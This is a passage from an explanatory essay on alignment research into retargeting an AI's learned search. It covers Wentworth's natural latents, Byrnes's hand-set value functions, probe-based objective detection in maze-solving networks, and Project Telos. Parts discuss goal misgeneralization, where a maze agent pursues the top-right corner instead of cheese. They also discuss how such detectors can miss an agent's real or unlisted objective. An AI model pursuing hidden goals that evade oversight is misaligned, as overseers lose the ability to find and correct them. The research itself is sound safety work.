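An AI's concept of human values could be similar, because training makes a network's concepts only as precise as the training task requires. A retargeted AI might behave well for a while, but as it learned finer distinctions, its old concept could come to mean any of several things, and the original edit wouldn't determine which. This could happen even if the developers knew exactly what they wanted, since they could only target concepts the AI already had. Wentworth raised a related problem in 2022,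 warning that the target might lose its meaning if the AI couldn't cope with changes in its basic picture of the world.

A possible remedy is to make the choice of target part of the training signal at every step. Training would then push the AI to develop more precise concepts of the things its developers care about. But the developers would need to specify those things well, because training an AI on a poor substitute for what they want is risky.

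Some comments on Wentworth's 2025 plan raise a more basic doubt. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans because of how human minds work, and an AI with a different design might not share them. The way people's values change as they learn and reflect may also depend on how human minds work. Developers might then have to point the AI at an indirect target, such as what people would want after much more thought, but an AI might not have a simple concept for that either. Another commenter added that an AI with a humanlike mind would be more likely to have the right concepts, but developers would still have to find them in order to point at them.

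At the end of 2025, Wentworth's overall plan was still to understand abstraction well enough to build reliable interpretability tools, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and retarget the search. His research mostly concerns the assumption about concepts. He and his collaborators have developed a theory of "natural latents", which are summaries that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system and that account for what those parts have in common. For example, different small regions of a gas all give roughly the same estimate of its energy.

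This could eventually explain which concepts different minds should share. But Wentworth says that how trained networks represent such structure is still a wide-open question, and developers would need the answer to find a concept inside an AI.

### Building the search on purpose

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI designs resembling the human brain, pointed out that developers could build a search themselves instead of waiting for training to produce one. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of the world, a planner that people designed uses the model to consider possible actions, and a value function scores the results. Engineers could look for concepts in the world model and set the value of each one by hand.

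Byrnes develops this idea in *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023). *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) describes the method as activating a set of representations in the system's learning part, then setting the weights that lead from them. In a human, this would be a bit like strengthening the connections from a thought to the brain's dopamine system while the person was thinking it, so that the thought became highly attractive.

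This answers Shah's doubt about whether a search will exist, and it makes the search easy to find. Most of the other problems remain, as Byrnes recognised in his list of open questions. Engineers would have to decide which concepts the AI should value and by how much. They would also have to handle unusual cases, which the AI might create itself by inventing new kinds of plan. Early in training, the AI would not yet have learned the concepts they wanted it to value. Its own intentions might be especially hard to identify, because engineers can't show it a picture of an intention and see which neurons respond.

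Byrnes said he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, by which he meant one much better than today's world rather than a perfect one. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he still listed changing an AI's desires in this way as one of two general approaches to alignment, and he called both sketchy. The approach is useful only if developers build AI with a separate planner and value function.

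### Reading an objective from the inside

People have to detect an AI's objective before they can edit or check it. In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation* (2023), Colognese examined whether detecting and evaluating an AI's objectives would be enough for alignment under ideal conditions. In *High-level interpretability*, published later that year, Colognese and Jose tested a simple detector on the maze-solving networks from the goal misgeneralization work.

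They define an internal objective as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to the target outcome. A thermostat's objective is its stored temperature, and a traditional chess program's is the function that evaluates positions. The definition doesn't require the agent to search, so it also covers agents that rely on heuristics. If an agent does have a retargetable search, the search's target is one kind of objective, so a method for finding and modifying objectives could be used to retarget the search.

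Colognese and Jose expected an objective to contain information about things in the agent's surroundings that are relevant to its target. A mouse looking for cheese has to keep track of where the cheese is, but it can ignore other objects. They therefore trained probes on the activations from about 1,500 mazes and compared three networks:

- a network that had learned to find cheese anywhere in a large region of the maze
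- a network that had learned to go to the top right corner
- an untrained network

The probes located the cheese more accurately in the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in those of the other two networks. When the researchers added a red gem to the mazes, the later layers of the cheese-seeking network carried clear information about the cheese and the mouse, but little about the gem. Probes could locate the gem about as well in the untrained network as in the cheese-seeking one.

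These results fit the predictions, but the method can't identify an objective by itself. It requires a list of possible targets to test, and it can't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, since both need to know where the cheese is. All the networks tracked the top right corner, so an overseer using this method also couldn't detect the goal of reaching it, even though that goal made this maze a well-known example of misalignment.

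Colognese and Jose had originally described the probe scores as a measure of mutual information, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A commenter pointed out that this was wrong. If *X* is the position of the cheese, *M* is the picture of the maze and *h*(*M*) is the set of activations the network computes from it, then

*I*(*X*; *h*(*M*)) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*)

so no layer can contain more information about the cheese than the picture does. Probes measure how easily a simple model can use the information. Colognese and Jose added a correction to the post. The results still show that the cheese-seeking network keeps the position of the cheese in an accessible form, but the researchers did not change those activations to see whether the mouse would respond.

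They acknowledged a more basic problem: they had no method for locating the mechanism that selects actions, and assumed it would be in the middle or later layers. Without that method, they couldn't distinguish an objective from ordinary knowledge about the world. The edits to channel 55 had the same problem, since a mark that attracts the mouse could represent a goal or a false sighting of cheese.

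Project Telos, a more recent effort, tests both an agent's behaviour and what it represents internally. Its researchers propose moving the goal and checking whether the agent's internal record of its distance from the goal changes to match. An agent that seems incompetent might have an accurate record of its distance from something else, which would suggest that it is pursuing another objective. This could help researchers detect goals that nobody had thought to list, although they would still have to work out what those goals were.

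### What a full demonstration would require

Nobody has yet retargeted a learned search in the way Wentworth proposed. A convincing demonstration would need four things in the same system:

- **A search process that researchers have located.** The analysis of the Sokoban network by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues comes nearest, though the search it describes finds a route for each box separately.
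- **A target that accepts goals the system never trained on.** Li's experiments with robots come nearest, since the edited robot often managed new combinations of tasks, but it had already practised each half of every combination.
- **No competing route to behaviour that still serves the old goal.** The work on forgotten chess puzzles by Sandmann and colleagues comes nearest, because steering weakened the late preference for safe moves that had overridden winning ones, but it also caused new mistakes.
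- **A usable concept of the desired goal.** Anthropic's experiments with rhyme come nearest, since an added feature could set the word that Claude wrote toward, but a single word is a far simpler target than what a user intends.

The new goal would also have to last. None of these four experiments tested whether an edit would survive further training.
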